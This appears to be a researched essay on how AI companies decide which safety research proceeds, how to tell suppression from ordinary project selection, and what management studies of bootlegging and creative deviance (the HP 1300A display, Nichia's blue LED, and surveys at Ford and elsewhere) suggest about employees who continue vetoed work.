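# When AI developers stop safety research, and whether the work continues unofficially

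## Who decides what safety research is done, and what counts as a veto

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Universities, charities and government institutes do some of it, and much of the rest happens inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers there are employees, and their managers decide which projects get staff and computers and which papers the company publishes. When a manager refuses, the researcher may drop the question, continue unofficially, or leave and pursue it elsewhere. The same conflict arose in industrial laboratories long before AI, over inventions that managers thought hopeless and studies of what a company's products did to people's health.

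A veto here means a manager's decision to stop a line of research, prevent it from starting, deny it resources or keep it unpublished. The term does not imply blame, because every laboratory has more ideas than money, and refusing some of them is part of a research manager's job.

### What the work needs from an employer

Safety research includes testing whether a model would help a user make a weapon and studying a model's internal computations for signs of deception. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches. It adds two approaches that academics and civil society groups were exploring but the three companies had not written about. For example, none of the companies had a paper specifically on the safety of several AI systems acting together. The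 survey also identifies three categories with few or no papers where the companies' incentives to do the research seemed unlikely to grow much stronger. It is now more than two years old and counts only work that the companies released. The absence of papers on a topic also does not prove that a company refused to study it, since nobody may have proposed it.

A project needs salaried time and a compute allocation, which is a share of the company's AI chips. Experiments on a large model use the same scarce chips that the company needs to train its next product and serve customers. A project often also needs access to unreleased models and to internal logs of what those models did in training and testing. Outsiders can study a model once it is on sale, but by then the company has already decided to sell it. As an example of the access involved, in October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from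 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Finally, to share the result, a researcher has to pass publication review, the company's internal approval of a paper before its authors submit or release it.

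Mainemelis's *Stealing Fire* (2010), a theory of why employees defy orders to drop an idea, points out that nobody needs permission to notice a problem or think about it. Permission matters once the idea starts to use materials, budgets or working hours. Most safety research on the newest models reaches that point early.

The manager who gives or withholds permission is not always a research manager. At OpenAI, the research leads for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. A spokesperson described this structure in a statement to TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), while denying a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team. The chief of OpenAI's economists, Aaron Chatterji, reported instead to the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane,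 according to a WIRED article that Gizmodo summarised. The economists' work on jobs is safety research only in a loose sense, but their findings about unemployment could go to an executive with different concerns from the one who receives findings about pathogens.

### Why do it inside the company at all

The argument for in-house research is mainly about access and timing. Staff can examine a model months before its public release, and they can change it, while outsiders can only warn about it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni claim that people in their position see risks before anyone else. OpenAI had just dismissed all three for policy breaches that they dispute. They also say that safety staff depend on outside experts to decide how to respond to those risks, so their letter hardly supports keeping the work in-house.

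One objection to in-house safety research is that the employer has an interest in the results. A customer who buys a slightly safer model avoids only a small part of the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone, so sales alone give a company little reason to study catastrophes. But companies do want models that follow instructions and avoid running up unauthorised computing bills, and research on failures to do so can also bear on larger dangers. Keeping results inside one company also disadvantages others, because a second developer has to repeat the experiment or build its own model without the findings.

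Outside evaluators, independent organisations that a developer lets examine its models or records, have faced a version of the same problem. In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that, according to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish; with new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text and that it redacted only confidential information.

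METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how such terms work in practice. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying that it could speed up other developers. METR was also allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly where, whereas they usually don't know that an employee's paper exists when a company holds it back.

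### Four forms of veto

A manager can refuse a safety project at any point where it needs something from the company, and can also refuse to act on the work once it is finished.

- A veto of direction forbids the question. The chief executive of Nichia, a Japanese company, ordered a scientist to stop his research on bright LED lighting, in Mainemelis's account.
- A veto of resources permits the question and withholds the means. In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI; the New Yorker later reported that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent, as Tech Brew relates.
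- A veto of publication keeps finished work inside. A departing OpenAI researcher accused the company of silencing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*; OpenAI denies it and says that it has expanded its economic research.
- A veto of use in a product accepts the finding and leaves the product alone. The New York Times accused OpenAI of knowing the mental health risks of an addictive chatbot design and pursuing it anyway, in Gizmodo's summary.

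What counts as a veto is not sharply defined. If the New Yorker's figure is right, the OpenAI team had between a twentieth and a tenth of the computing power it expected, and with that little, some questions become impossible to study even though nobody has forbidden them. Of the four examples, the product one fits the definition least well. An ignored warning is a veto only if somebody proposed a change and a manager rejected it, and an accusation that a company knew of a risk does not show that this happened.

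### Telling suppression from ordinary selection

A veto is suppression when a manager gives it because the findings would be unwelcome. Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, defines suppression in science generally as discrediting or silencing a scientist or a claim in ways that break the accepted standards of scientific conduct. He concedes that the same act can look to the other side like necessary policing of bad work. His definition also needs some adjustment for companies, because academic scientists share at least a rough idea of what an editor or a funder may do, whereas no general rule entitles an employee to publish. A company's veto should be judged against what the company promised and how it treated comparable work.

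Managers can have good reasons to block safety research. The method may be weak, or another team may already have run the experiment. A paper may reveal trade secrets, or dangerous details, such as a working recipe for defeating a model's safeguards, that would help attackers more than defenders. Chips are also scarce enough that a sound project can be passed over for a better one. But a manager who really objects to the result can cite any of these reasons instead. An outsider would want to know whether the manager would have refused the same study if it had found the opposite.

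Nobody can rerun the decision to see whether different findings would have changed it, but its timing is weak evidence of the motive. A manager who rejected a proposal before any data existed was not reacting to the data, though he may have guessed what they would show. If the company withdrew support just after senior executives received a draft with unfavorable findings, and it blames a problem with the method, it should explain why nobody raised that problem earlier.

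A manager's reasons are more useful if they were written down at the time, because others can check them. A reviewer who objects to the method should say what change would be enough. A manager who claims duplication should name the other project, and one who says chips are scarce should be able to show it in the allocation records. Dangerous details usually take up only part of a paper, so a manager who accepts the conclusion can ask the researchers to cut those pages and release the rest. Trade secrets are harder to assess because outsiders cannot weigh a secret they have not seen. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the AI companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. Without written reasons, the two sides tend to be left with one's word against the other's. OpenAI says that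 three researchers it dismissed broke clear policies on sensitive information; the researchers say that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The most informative evidence is whether favourable work was held to the same standard. Brian Martin, a social scientist who has studied attacks on dissenting experts for decades, calls this the double standard test, and Delborne adopts it. *Advice for dissident scholars* gives the example of a researcher who is denied promotion for lack of publications. The test is whether colleagues with the same record, who had never refused to add the boss's name to their papers, were also denied promotion. At an AI company, the test would compare the treatment of a paper on a model's harms with that of a paper on its benefits that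 used equally thin data.

A rule that looks neutral can still fail this comparison. In *AI Politics 13*, a newsletter commentary on OpenAI, Saunders attributes to Lehane a rule against releasing problems without solutions. Such a rule may prevent needless public alarm, but it burdens only unwelcome findings, because good news needs no solution.

Even a proven double standard may be justified. Delborne describes how journals and funders plainly held proponents of paranormal research to a stricter standard, and allows that this may have been rational because claims that would overturn accepted ideas need stronger evidence. A company could likewise argue that a paper likely to set off a regulatory inquiry needs stronger evidence. Research that later turns out to be right was not necessarily suppressed either, since, as Mainemelis notes, no one can be sure whether an order to drop a new idea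 is correct when a manager gives it. *Advice for dissident scholars* recommends also looking for a pattern of similar cases, but warns that there is "never a final proof".

### What researchers do after a refusal

Many researchers whose work is refused simply comply. Their colleagues may see the refusal and adjust too, and managers rarely have to veto proposals once staff have learned which ones not to submit. Delborne cites Joanna Kempner's interviews with thirty scientists at the US National Institutes of Health who had come under political attack for their research. Half later removed controversial words from their proposals, and about a quarter avoided controversial topics entirely.

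Other researchers appeal when a request is refused. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff escalate a concern, anonymously if they wish, and the company says it does not tolerate retaliation. The policy covers possible breaches of law or company rules and serious risks to health or safety, so a researcher who was refused chips would presumably have to argue that the refusal itself created such a risk.

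Unofficial continuation is unapproved work on a vetoed question inside the company, done openly or in secret. Continuation elsewhere is work that resumes at a university, a nonprofit or a competitor after the researcher leaves. Disclosure is telling a regulator, a journalist or the public about the finding or the refusal. A leaked memo, for example, can make a result known without advancing the research. One person may do several of these over a few years, complying at first and publishing from a new job later.

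Management scholars have studied unofficial continuation, or something close to it, as bootlegging and creative deviance. As *Going Underground* uses the term, bootlegging is work that employees take up on their own initiative, without formal support and often without senior management's knowledge, to produce innovations that benefit the company. Creative deviance is Mainemelis's term for violating a manager's order to stop working on a new idea, whether secretly or openly. Bootlegging doesn't require such an order, and a bootlegger may never have asked for permission. An employee who is told to stop and continues in secret for the company's benefit is doing both.

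Some companies let staff spend 15 per cent of their hours on ideas of their own choosing, and a researcher who uses those hours to explore a neglected risk breaks no rule. Whistleblowing exposes wrongdoing, and Mainemelis places it among acts that break a company's norm to honour a norm of the wider society. Creative deviance, on his account, appeals to no such higher norm. Employers may also punish experts whom it is not useful to call whistleblowers. Martin (1996), in *Critics of pesticides*, argues that "suppression of dissent" better describes the dismissals, transfers and blocked grants that such critics have faced.

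Safety research doesn't fit these definitions neatly. An engineer who builds a forbidden display hopes that the company will one day sell it. A researcher who measures, against orders, how often a chatbot encourages self-harm may lose the company customers, even if the finding spares it a lawsuit later. She may also continue because she believes she owes the public an answer, which is close to a whistleblower's motive, although she hasn't disclosed anything.

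### Why the record is thin

Masoudnia (2012), in *Bootlegging in high technology R&D departments*, describes bootlegging, or work that employees hide from their managers, as one of the least researched aspects of innovation because employees hide it from scholars too. He notes that most of the few existing studies rest on one or a small number of cases. The cases that become known are a skewed sample, because a company may celebrate a forbidden project that made money but has little reason to remember those that failed.

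Accounts of vetoes at AI companies are also skewed because most come from people who have left. Former employees know things that outsiders don't and can speak more freely than current staff, but they saw only part of the decision, and some left angry. The company often replies with a general denial, and any notes the manager made stay in its files. Unofficial continuation is even harder to observe, because a current employee who admitted to it would risk both their job and the access the work depends on. If nobody has ever reported hidden safety research at a particular company, there may have been none, or someone may have done it and kept quiet.

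## Hewlett-Packard and Nichia: inventors who ignored an order to stop

In 1967 an engineer at Hewlett-Packard kept developing a display after David Packard, the company's co-founder, had told its managers to get rid of it. About two decades later a scientist at Nichia, a Japanese chemicals company, kept working on blue light after his chief executive had ordered him in writing to stop. Both products made a great deal of money, and both men are now standard examples of successful disobedience, though they had more help than popular accounts suggest.

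### The display David Packard did not want to see again

Chuck House joined Hewlett-Packard (HP), then a maker of electronic measuring instruments, in 1962. By 1966 he was working in its Colorado Springs division, which made oscilloscopes, instruments that draw an electrical signal as a moving line on a screen. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Chuck House* (2018), House put the division's market share at about 6 per cent when he joined it, against 91 per cent for its rival Tektronix.

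His boss let him choose from eighteen projects, and he took on a request from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a new control-tower screen. The existing screens used picture tubes 54 inches long. Milt Russell, a colleague, thought he could shorten the tube to 18 inches with a domed metal mesh that spread the electron beam across the glass. But the mesh also spread the dot the beam made. This blurred the letters, which was a problem because the FAA wanted a flight number beside each aircraft. The prototype was still very fast. Electrically charged plates steered its beam straight from point to point, whereas a television built up its picture line by line. A computer could therefore use the prototype to draw moving graphs and diagrams.

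In *The Inside Story of the HP 1300A X-Y Display*, House (2011) concedes that this was perhaps the moment to apologise to the FAA and cancel. Instead he asked to show the prototype to other possible customers. His managers refused because engineers did not visit customers without a sales representative, the trip would cost too much, and competitors might hear about the product. House answered that he was going to California for Christmas anyway, that sales staff could arrange the meetings, and that competitors would gain little from a product HP was about to drop. Dar Howard, his boss's boss, agreed. House took the front passenger seat out of his Volkswagen to make room for the display, met twenty potential customers in two weeks, and quoted them made-up prices and delivery dates.

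Packard came for the division's annual review in February. He asked House's team about the technology and, after the team had left the room, asked the executives about the market. They told him they had found only a few potential customers. The marketing manager, Bill Terry, put world demand at 31 units. Packard said that when he came back the next year he did not want to see the project in the lab.

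By House's own account, he heard of Packard's order only the next day and argued with his managers. Howard, a manager with a budget, was therefore the first to set the order aside, and he let the work continue for about nine months at an extra cost of roughly $60,000. Popular versions describe a personal confrontation instead. In the IT History Society's *Charles (Chuck) H. House*, Packard tells House that the display is a stupid idea and House builds it anyway.

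House kept his prototype, his small design team and some approved money. He lacked priority in the company's overloaded workshops, so he got the model shop to work weekend overtime for a case of beer and the toolmakers to work extra evenings for a keg. The manufacturing department, which could block any new product, voted against the display because it had no market forecast. House does not explain how the display went into production after that vote.

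Many people in Colorado Springs knew about this, but the founders were a thousand miles away in Palo Alto and visited once a year, so House had until the next review to get the display out of the lab. When Packard returned, he pounded the table and said he thought he had told them to kill it. House replied that Packard had only asked not to see it in the lab, and that it was now in production. House had followed the wording of the order but ignored its obvious purpose, which was to stop spending on a product that few people seemed to want. HP sold forty units in the first three months.

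House does not report that Packard punished anyone, but Howard removed House from programme management for giving the division a speech about how organisations resist a new idea and then take credit for it. House thinks the affair set his career back five years, although he came to see the removal as useful because he could not handle the politics of a larger market. In *Oh, those early Internet days*, House (2024) recalls that a division in Massachusetts also took over his graphics programme, because Packard thought it could sell displays faster. In 1982, though, HP made him its director of corporate engineering, with an office next to Packard's. His farewell gifts from Colorado included a certificate titled "Medal of Defiance".

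### How the details change between tellings

Nearly everything known about the case comes from House, who has told it many times.

| Detail | House in 2011 | House in 2018 | The medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the project | Early 1966 | 1965 | No date |
| Forecast of world demand | 31 units | 31 units | No more than 50 |
| Large displays sold | 17,000, for $35 million | 17,000, at about $2,000 each | 17,769 |
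| Surgeon who used one for the first artificial heart | Norman DeBakey | Denton Cooley | No mention |
| Part in the 1969 moon broadcast | Basis of the television picture | One faster circuit, not the whole display | No mention |

The order to stop, the continued work and the approximate sales stay the same across retellings. The sales figures are also consistent, since 17,000 displays at $2,000 each come to $34 million. The figure of 17,769 covers three large-screen models, not just the original display. House estimates that small-screen versions, which another engineer developed after his removal, sold a further 500,000 units for $200 million, so retellings that include them will give a much higher total. The stories about famous users are less dependable. It was Cooley who implanted the first artificial heart, in 1969.

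House thought the medal was a joke and threw it away, and he learned only twenty years later that Packard had approved it. He told the Computer History Museum that Packard had been worried about creativity fading at HP and wanted to show that staff could challenge their managers. The wording survives because Gifford Pinchot, a writer on corporate innovation, photographed the certificate in House's office. In the text that Mainemelis reproduces from Pinchot's book, HP praises House for defying "adverse market studies and surveys". The IT History Society instead quotes a line about "extraordinary contempt and defiance beyond the normal call of engineering duty". Both lines may come from the same certificate, but Packard's order to end the project doesn't appear in either.

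### Blue light at Nichia

A light-emitting diode (LED) is a semiconductor chip that glows when a current passes through it. By the late 1980s, manufacturers had been selling red and green LEDs for years, but nobody could make a bright blue one, which was needed for a good white lamp.

Mainemelis bases his one-paragraph account on Bob Johnstone's 2007 book about the scientist, Shuji Nakamura. In this version, Nakamura asked for costly equipment to pursue something the industry had failed to achieve in thirty years, and his boss told him to stop. He built the equipment himself and ignored written orders for several months. His breakthrough came from phosphor, the only material Nichia had available.

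That summary runs two inventions together and leaves out Nakamura's early backing. The light in his diode came from gallium nitride, a crystal that most laboratories had abandoned because it was hard to grow without flaws. Phosphor, a powder that Nichia already sold, was used in the white lamp that followed. A coating of it turns part of the blue light yellow, and the mixture looks white. Nichia's founder, Nobuo Ogawa, approved the blue LED project in 1988, committed several million dollars to it and sent Nakamura to the University of Florida for a year to learn how to grow crystals from hot gases. The order to stop came after the founder's son-in-law, Eiji Ogawa, became president. By then Nakamura had a reactor, and he rebuilt it so that a second stream of gas pressed the ingredients against the hot surface, which produced much better crystals.

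Both inventors had the most expensive thing they needed before anyone told them to stop. House had a working prototype and Nakamura had a reactor, so to continue they mainly needed their own time and modest sums. A safety researcher who needs a new allocation of AI chips for each large experiment is in a weaker position, because a manager can end the work by declining the next request.

Nakamura's disobedience was hardly secret either, since his boss kept sending him written orders to stop. It is less clear why Nichia did not dismiss him or lock the laboratory. The founder stayed on as chairman and may have protected him, but that is a guess.

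Nichia announced a bright blue LED in November 1993 and came to dominate a large market. It paid Nakamura 20,000 yen, less than $200, for the patent on his modified reactor. He left in 1999 for the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Nichia then sued him in the United States over trade secrets. In 2001 he sued Nichia in Tokyo under a law that entitled employees to reasonable payment for inventions their employers took over.

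The main dispute was over how much of the invention's value came from Nakamura. In January 2004 the Tokyo District Court put Nichia's profit from its exclusive rights at about 120.8 billion yen and credited him with half, or 60.4 billion. It awarded him 20 billion yen, then about $190 million, because he had claimed only that much. Nichia appealed, arguing that many of its employees had made the blue LED possible. A year later, after the high court proposed an inventor's share of 5 per cent, the two sides settled for about 840 million yen, some 4 per cent of the award. Nichia had paid for the reactor and the salaries, but its president had also tried to end the research, which made it awkward for the company to claim most of the credit.

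In 2014 Nakamura shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Isamu Akasaki and Hiroshi Amano, who had solved earlier problems with gallium nitride at Nagoya University. Their work suggests that someone would eventually have developed bright blue LEDs even if Nakamura had obeyed the order to stop, though it might well not have been Nichia.

### Why a company might put up with disobedience

Mainemelis looks to the employers, rather than the two men's stubbornness, to explain both cases. He builds on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea that people break rules when their society teaches them to want something and then blocks the permitted ways of getting it. A company that praises new ideas, trains people to have them and rewards those who speak up will receive more proposals, but its money and equipment do not grow to match. Mainemelis calls the resulting shortage structural strain.

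As a hypothetical example, a laboratory that can fund 20 projects and receives 50 proposals has to refuse 30. If a campaign for new ideas doubles the proposals to 100, the refusals nearly triple to 80, and they go to the people the company has just persuaded to care.

Two practices that research managers usually consider good make disobedience more likely. Researchers who are free to choose their own tasks can carry on with a rejected idea unobserved. Giving an idea time to develop before judging it leads to a better judgement, but it also lets the researcher become attached to the idea, so a rejection hurts more.

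The company's reaction affects how much more disobedience follows. Quick, severe and certain punishment would deter it, but staff might conclude that proposing ideas was dangerous. If managers never punished anyone, their orders would mean nothing. Mainemelis expects a company that values creativity above obedience to enforce its orders selectively. It will treat sabotage or leaks to competitors more harshly than unauthorised inventing. It will punish some inventors and overlook or reward others, so that nobody can count on forgiveness. Any reprimand will be for breaking an order, and any prize will be for the product. Meanwhile, the company learns at little expense whether the idea works, and the employee takes the blame if the project fails.

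HP fits much of this. House remembered that the company gave its engineers a workbench and a lot of freedom. Packard was furious but then let the display stay on sale, and the wording of the medal celebrated the sales but left out the order to stop. 3M's official history similarly praised an engineer named Vytlacil for persevering "in classic 3M style" with a tape-slitting machine after his boss had told him to turn to other work or lose his job.

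But the HP case cannot count as a test of the theory, because Mainemelis used it to build the theory. He also describes the disobedient employee as carrying the risk, whereas at HP Howard shared it by approving the money. Nichia fits less well. Nobody there seems to have been overwhelmed with proposals; a new president disagreed with his predecessor about one costly project. The unenforced written orders look like selective enforcement, but the president may equally not have known how to stop a determined scientist with an influential patron. Mainemelis does not claim that managers plan any of this, which makes his account more believable but also makes it hard to tell a company that regulates disobedience from one that merely fails to prevent it.

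### Was the order wrong when Packard gave it?

In Mainemelis's view, a manager who orders an employee to drop a new idea cannot know whether the order is correct, and neither can an employee who defies it. This departs from earlier research by Barry Staw and Richard Boettger, who treated managers' orders as either correct or incorrect from the start, so that defying a bad order was valuable and defying a good one was needless.

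Managers can make better or worse bets without being certain. Packard knew that the display had failed the FAA's requirement and that his executives saw almost no other market. Stopping was sensible on that evidence. House objected that the forecast of 31 units was closer to a guess than a study. He had just met twenty potential customers, but nobody asked him about the market because he was only the designer. His own evidence was also flawed, since the customers were reacting to invented prices. Packard might have decided differently, or at least ordered a proper study, if he had asked House about buyers before House left the room.

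HP eventually learned from its sales who was right. Research on a product's harms can't be judged that way, because a finding that keeps a dangerous product off the market brings in no revenue and no one sees the harm it prevents.

### The failures that nobody wrote up

Mainemelis opens his article with five examples that all led to something people came to value: the display, the LED, the tape slitter, the film *The Godfather* and a sports car, the Pontiac Fiero. This is survivorship bias, judging a practice by the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. Five successes could come from ten acts of disobedience or from ten thousand, and the advice to a researcher would be very different in each case.

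House's route to fame shows how strong the filter is. Pinchot happened to see the certificate while picking up his briefcase. In November 1984 HP's public relations staff wanted to keep Pinchot's chapter about House out of print, but Packard overruled them. They then turned down national press coverage. At a management meeting in January 1985, chief operating officer Dean Morton learned that three leading business publications had dropped HP's annual press conference to attend one at Apple. He demanded to know whether HP had anyone exciting. House mentioned the interviews the company had just declined, and Morton told him to accept them. If House's display had sold only 31 units, there would have been no certificate for Pinchot to notice, and House would have had nothing to offer Morton.

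Mainemelis's theory implies that failures are common. He expects forbidden projects to succeed less often than approved ones, because they tend to be riskier and to get less money and less advice from colleagues. He expects those that succeed to produce more radical results. He also says that an employee's faith in an idea is not a reliable sign of its worth. An anonymous survey of hidden projects could recover some of the missing failures if it asked how the projects ended.

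*Now You Do It, Now You Don't* (Shukla and Kark, 2020) gives more attention to the harms: wasted time, money and materials, a damaged reputation, and a worse relationship with the manager. It is also a theoretical paper and does not count cases. It concentrates on people who disobey to help others, a motive closer to that of many safety researchers than House's love of moving pictures. Shukla and Kark argue that such people tend to take in the information that suits their purpose. If so, a researcher who is convinced that her work will save lives may be slow to notice that it is failing. Yet the article opens with a success, Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. Brigadier General Daniel Gold pushed ahead with it in 2005 without full authorisation. The State Comptroller criticised how it was done, but Gold won the Israel Defense Prize in 2012.

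House also worked on projects that did not become legends. Before the display, he built a programmable oscilloscope with full approval, but it could show only one signal at a time, so users had nothing to compare that signal with. In 1970 HP asked him to design a rival to a large new Tektronix instrument. He had a budget of $2 million and was two years behind Tektronix, which had already spent $7 million, and his team could not get the wiring to work. At the review he told Packard and Bill Hewlett, the other founder, that they should cancel the project, and they agreed immediately. He used the remaining twelve minutes to describe a different problem customers had mentioned, how to check the ones and zeros inside a digital circuit. The idea became the logic analyser, which he regards as the capstone of his work at HP.

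## Company surveys of hidden research projects

People remember House and Nakamura because their inventions sold. To learn what usually happens to hidden projects, management scholars have also had to study small and failed ones, mainly through surveys and interviews in industrial research and development (R&D). The employees they studied mostly hoped to benefit their employer, for example with a cheaper process or a new consumer product. None of these scholars sampled safety research, so their results about how engineers treat promising ideas are only indirect evidence about what a researcher does with an unwelcome finding.

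### How common hidden projects are

Estimates of how common hidden projects are vary widely. *Mining Underground Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the highest, from a survey of R&D employees at Ford Motor Company. *Path dependency in unplanned R&D* (Augsdörfer, 2004) gives a much lower one, from interviews in England, France and Germany. Augsdörfer generally tried to interview both the head of R&D and one bootlegger at each company. *Going Underground*, by Criscuolo, Salter and ter Wal, draws on a survey of all 600 senior scientists and engineers on the technical career ladder of a large multinational, which they call Neptune. They received 408 replies, of which 238 were complete enough to analyse.

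| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Sloan Management Review | R&D employees at Ford | Had developed projects without a manager's consent, 2018 to 2021 | 45% of respondents |
| Augsdörfer | 123 interviews at 57 companies | Secret, unauthorised research for the company's benefit | 5–10% of researchers, for 5–10% of working hours |
| *Going Underground* | 238 senior technical staff at one company | Share of a typical week in 2007 spent on unofficial side projects | 14% on average |

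Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. The Ford figure covers a four-year period, so it could include employees who did unapproved work only briefly. Augsdörfer counted people who stood out as bootleggers, and he calculates that they use less than 1 per cent of a laboratory's total labour. Neptune's 14 per cent is an average over the whole sample, but the sample consisted of senior specialists without project management duties, who probably had more freedom than junior staff to rearrange their week. The questionnaire also used mild phrases such as "unofficial projects", because stronger ones might have put people off. A boss may therefore have known about some of the reported work and not minded it.

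All three figures depend on people describing their own rule-breaking, and the scholars disagree about which way that biases the answers. Augsdörfer found that his interviewees liked to show off, so he suspects that the true number of bootleggers is even lower than his estimate. Criscuolo and her colleagues worried that staff would underreport bootlegging. Neptune's management supported their survey, and staff they had interviewed were afraid that senior managers would find out and punish them. The researchers therefore made the survey anonymous and didn't mention bootlegging as an interest of theirs in the invitation.

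Both worries are reasonable. People who agree to talk to a visiting scholar about their secret projects have a reason to embellish, and people filling in a form endorsed by their employer have a reason to be careful. At Ford, people who were proud of a project may also have been more likely to respond. Bootlegging is clearly an ordinary part of corporate research, but these studies do not give a rate that can be applied to other companies.

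### Mostly small improvements

Augsdörfer wanted to test path dependency, the idea that what a firm already knows limits what it can develop next. Official projects are a poor test because managers choose them to fit the firm's strategy. Bootleggers choose their own projects, so if these also stay close to the firm's existing work, the firm's accumulated knowledge must be limiting their choices.

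At one engineering company, Augsdörfer found that 40 per cent of hidden activity was pre-research, meaning small experiments to check that an objective was feasible before anyone put it into the annual plan. Another 34 per cent was work to improve existing products and processes, and 20 per cent was troubleshooting, which often meant helping a colleague fix a mistake before it got them into trouble. New products and processes accounted for only 5 per cent, and pure science for 1 per cent. Augsdörfer warns that his figures give a rough picture and have no real statistical value.

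Earlier writers often expected hidden projects to produce breakthroughs. Augsdörfer thinks they expected this because they mainly studied the radical successes. Masoudnia (2012) interviewed 55 bootleggers and also found that their work seldom led to radical innovation.

One practical reason for this is that a person working alone with borrowed equipment can do only so much. Augsdörfer's example is a modern paint spray gun, which needs expertise in electronics, mechanics, fluid mechanics and pneumatics. A lone engineer can improve part of it but can hardly design a new one. Whole teams sometimes bootleg together, which gives them more skills but requires more people to keep quiet.

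Criscuolo and her colleagues give more weight to novelty. They argue that bootlegging helps people partly because it lets them explore ideas that official projects would rule out. But their survey measured how well employees performed, not how original their hidden projects were, so many small improvements could also explain the results.

### Why people keep quiet

Masoudnia argues that the many reasons bootleggers give for working in secret all stem from uncertainty, mostly about whether the technology will work. A company wants evidence before it approves a project, but the engineer cannot get the evidence without doing some of the work. Working unofficially lets the engineer gather that evidence, and abandon a bad idea without having to explain the failure to anyone.

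Neptune's rules made hidden projects more tempting. Staff had no free time for their own projects and had to declare how they spent their hours, which managers audited. One product developer thought it was a mistake to ask management about anything new, because managers disliked risk and would always refuse. At Ford, some employees pursued hidden projects because they wanted to solve a work problem quickly or did not want to spend time getting permission, while others were just curious.

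Hidden projects are often only partly secret. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, many R&D managers think such projects are harmless and possibly useful, and do not object as long as people do their official jobs. Augsdörfer found that nearly all bottom-up ideas begin without formal approval, but often with a manager's tacit consent. Managers become less willing to ignore a project as it grows.

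Masoudnia's interviewees mostly bootlegged during working hours and mixed the hidden work with their official projects. They used spare resources first, then diverted resources from approved work when those ran out. Besides using up materials, this may delay a project that the company is counting on. The companies Augsdörfer studied saw such delays as by far the biggest danger.

Uncertainty also explains why many bootleggers expect to come into the open eventually. A senior engineer at Neptune said that he and a colleague had proposed a product and were told consumers would hate it. They made some by hand and gave it to people nearby. When management dismissed the idea again, they replied that nine of the ten people who had tried it thought it was fantastic. He said such data "changes the whole power balance".

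That strategy works on a manager who doubts that a product will sell. It is less likely to work on one who fears what a safety study will show, because stronger evidence of harm would give him more reason to stop the study. A researcher may still want better data to convince someone more senior, or to be sure of the result before going public, but she can't count on it to persuade the manager who refused.

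### Telling the boss first

Masoudnia found that bootleggers usually reveal a project in two stages. They first go to their direct manager, if they have satisfactory results and get on well with that manager. They may want technical advice, more resources, or someone who can protect the project from interruption and later present it to senior people. If the manager supports them, they normally carry on in secret.

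People running hidden projects usually seek formal approval only when they are confident of getting it and cannot get any further unofficially. Some skip the first stage, sometimes the two stages merge, and some projects never reach anyone in authority.

Howard protected House's display in this way at Hewlett-Packard. Such arrangements make it harder to say whether "the company" knew about a project, because a chief executive may honestly deny knowing about work that a middle manager has protected for months. An employee whose direct manager is hostile may have to choose between complete secrecy and giving up.

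Masoudnia found his interviewees through personal contacts and engineering conferences rather than through their employers. This probably made them more candid, but it means he cannot say what proportion of all employees bootleg. He may also have missed people who lost their jobs after an early disclosure went badly.

Masoudnia's sample includes failures. The 55 interviewees had pursued 189 hidden projects in two years. These had produced 81 innovations, although some projects were still unfinished. Masoudnia adds that even failed projects may benefit the company by solving a problem or teaching people something.

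The companies Augsdörfer studied reported better results. Of the bootleg projects they described to him, 26 had gone on to formal development or were expected to, and three had been dropped. But the companies chose which projects to tell him about and, as he says, had reasons to pick successful ones. When he asked them to compare the technical success of hidden and official projects in general, official projects came out ahead in seven answers, hidden ones came out ahead in two, and the two kinds were equal in one.

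### Who benefited at Neptune

The most detailed evidence on whether bootlegging helps the bootlegger comes from Neptune. Each year a committee of managers compared its technical staff and gave some a top innovation rating, which affected pay and promotion. In the sample, 24 per cent had received it. The survey asked people for their rating, then measured their bootlegging by having them score statements about unofficial work from 1 to 7 and report the share of a typical week they gave to it.

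Employees who scored higher on either measure tended to get better ratings. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much people differ) on the scale of statements raised the chance of a top rating by 6 per cent. The same increase in time, from 14 to 23 per cent of the week in 2007, raised the chance of a top rating three years later by 17 per cent. Criscuolo and her colleagues calculated these effects for someone who worked at headquarters and had already won the top rating, so the figures may not apply to a typical employee.

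The benefit also depended on a person's colleagues. In units that won few top ratings, spending more time on hidden projects didn't improve an individual's chances of getting one. It helped only in units where others bootlegged too. The proposed explanation is that successful units have spare resources and less need to enforce the rules, and that experienced bootleggers can show others how to get a hidden project approved.

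Partway through the study, Neptune introduced stricter procedures for selecting early-stage projects. Average bootlegging time fell, but some people increased theirs. They were less likely to get a top rating than colleagues who had spent as much time on it in 2007. Criscuolo and her colleagues suggest that these people drifted away from what the company wanted and found fewer colleagues willing to help. The penalty for increasing one's bootlegging was small. In the study's standardised units, it was about an eighth as large as the advantage of having done more bootlegging in 2007.

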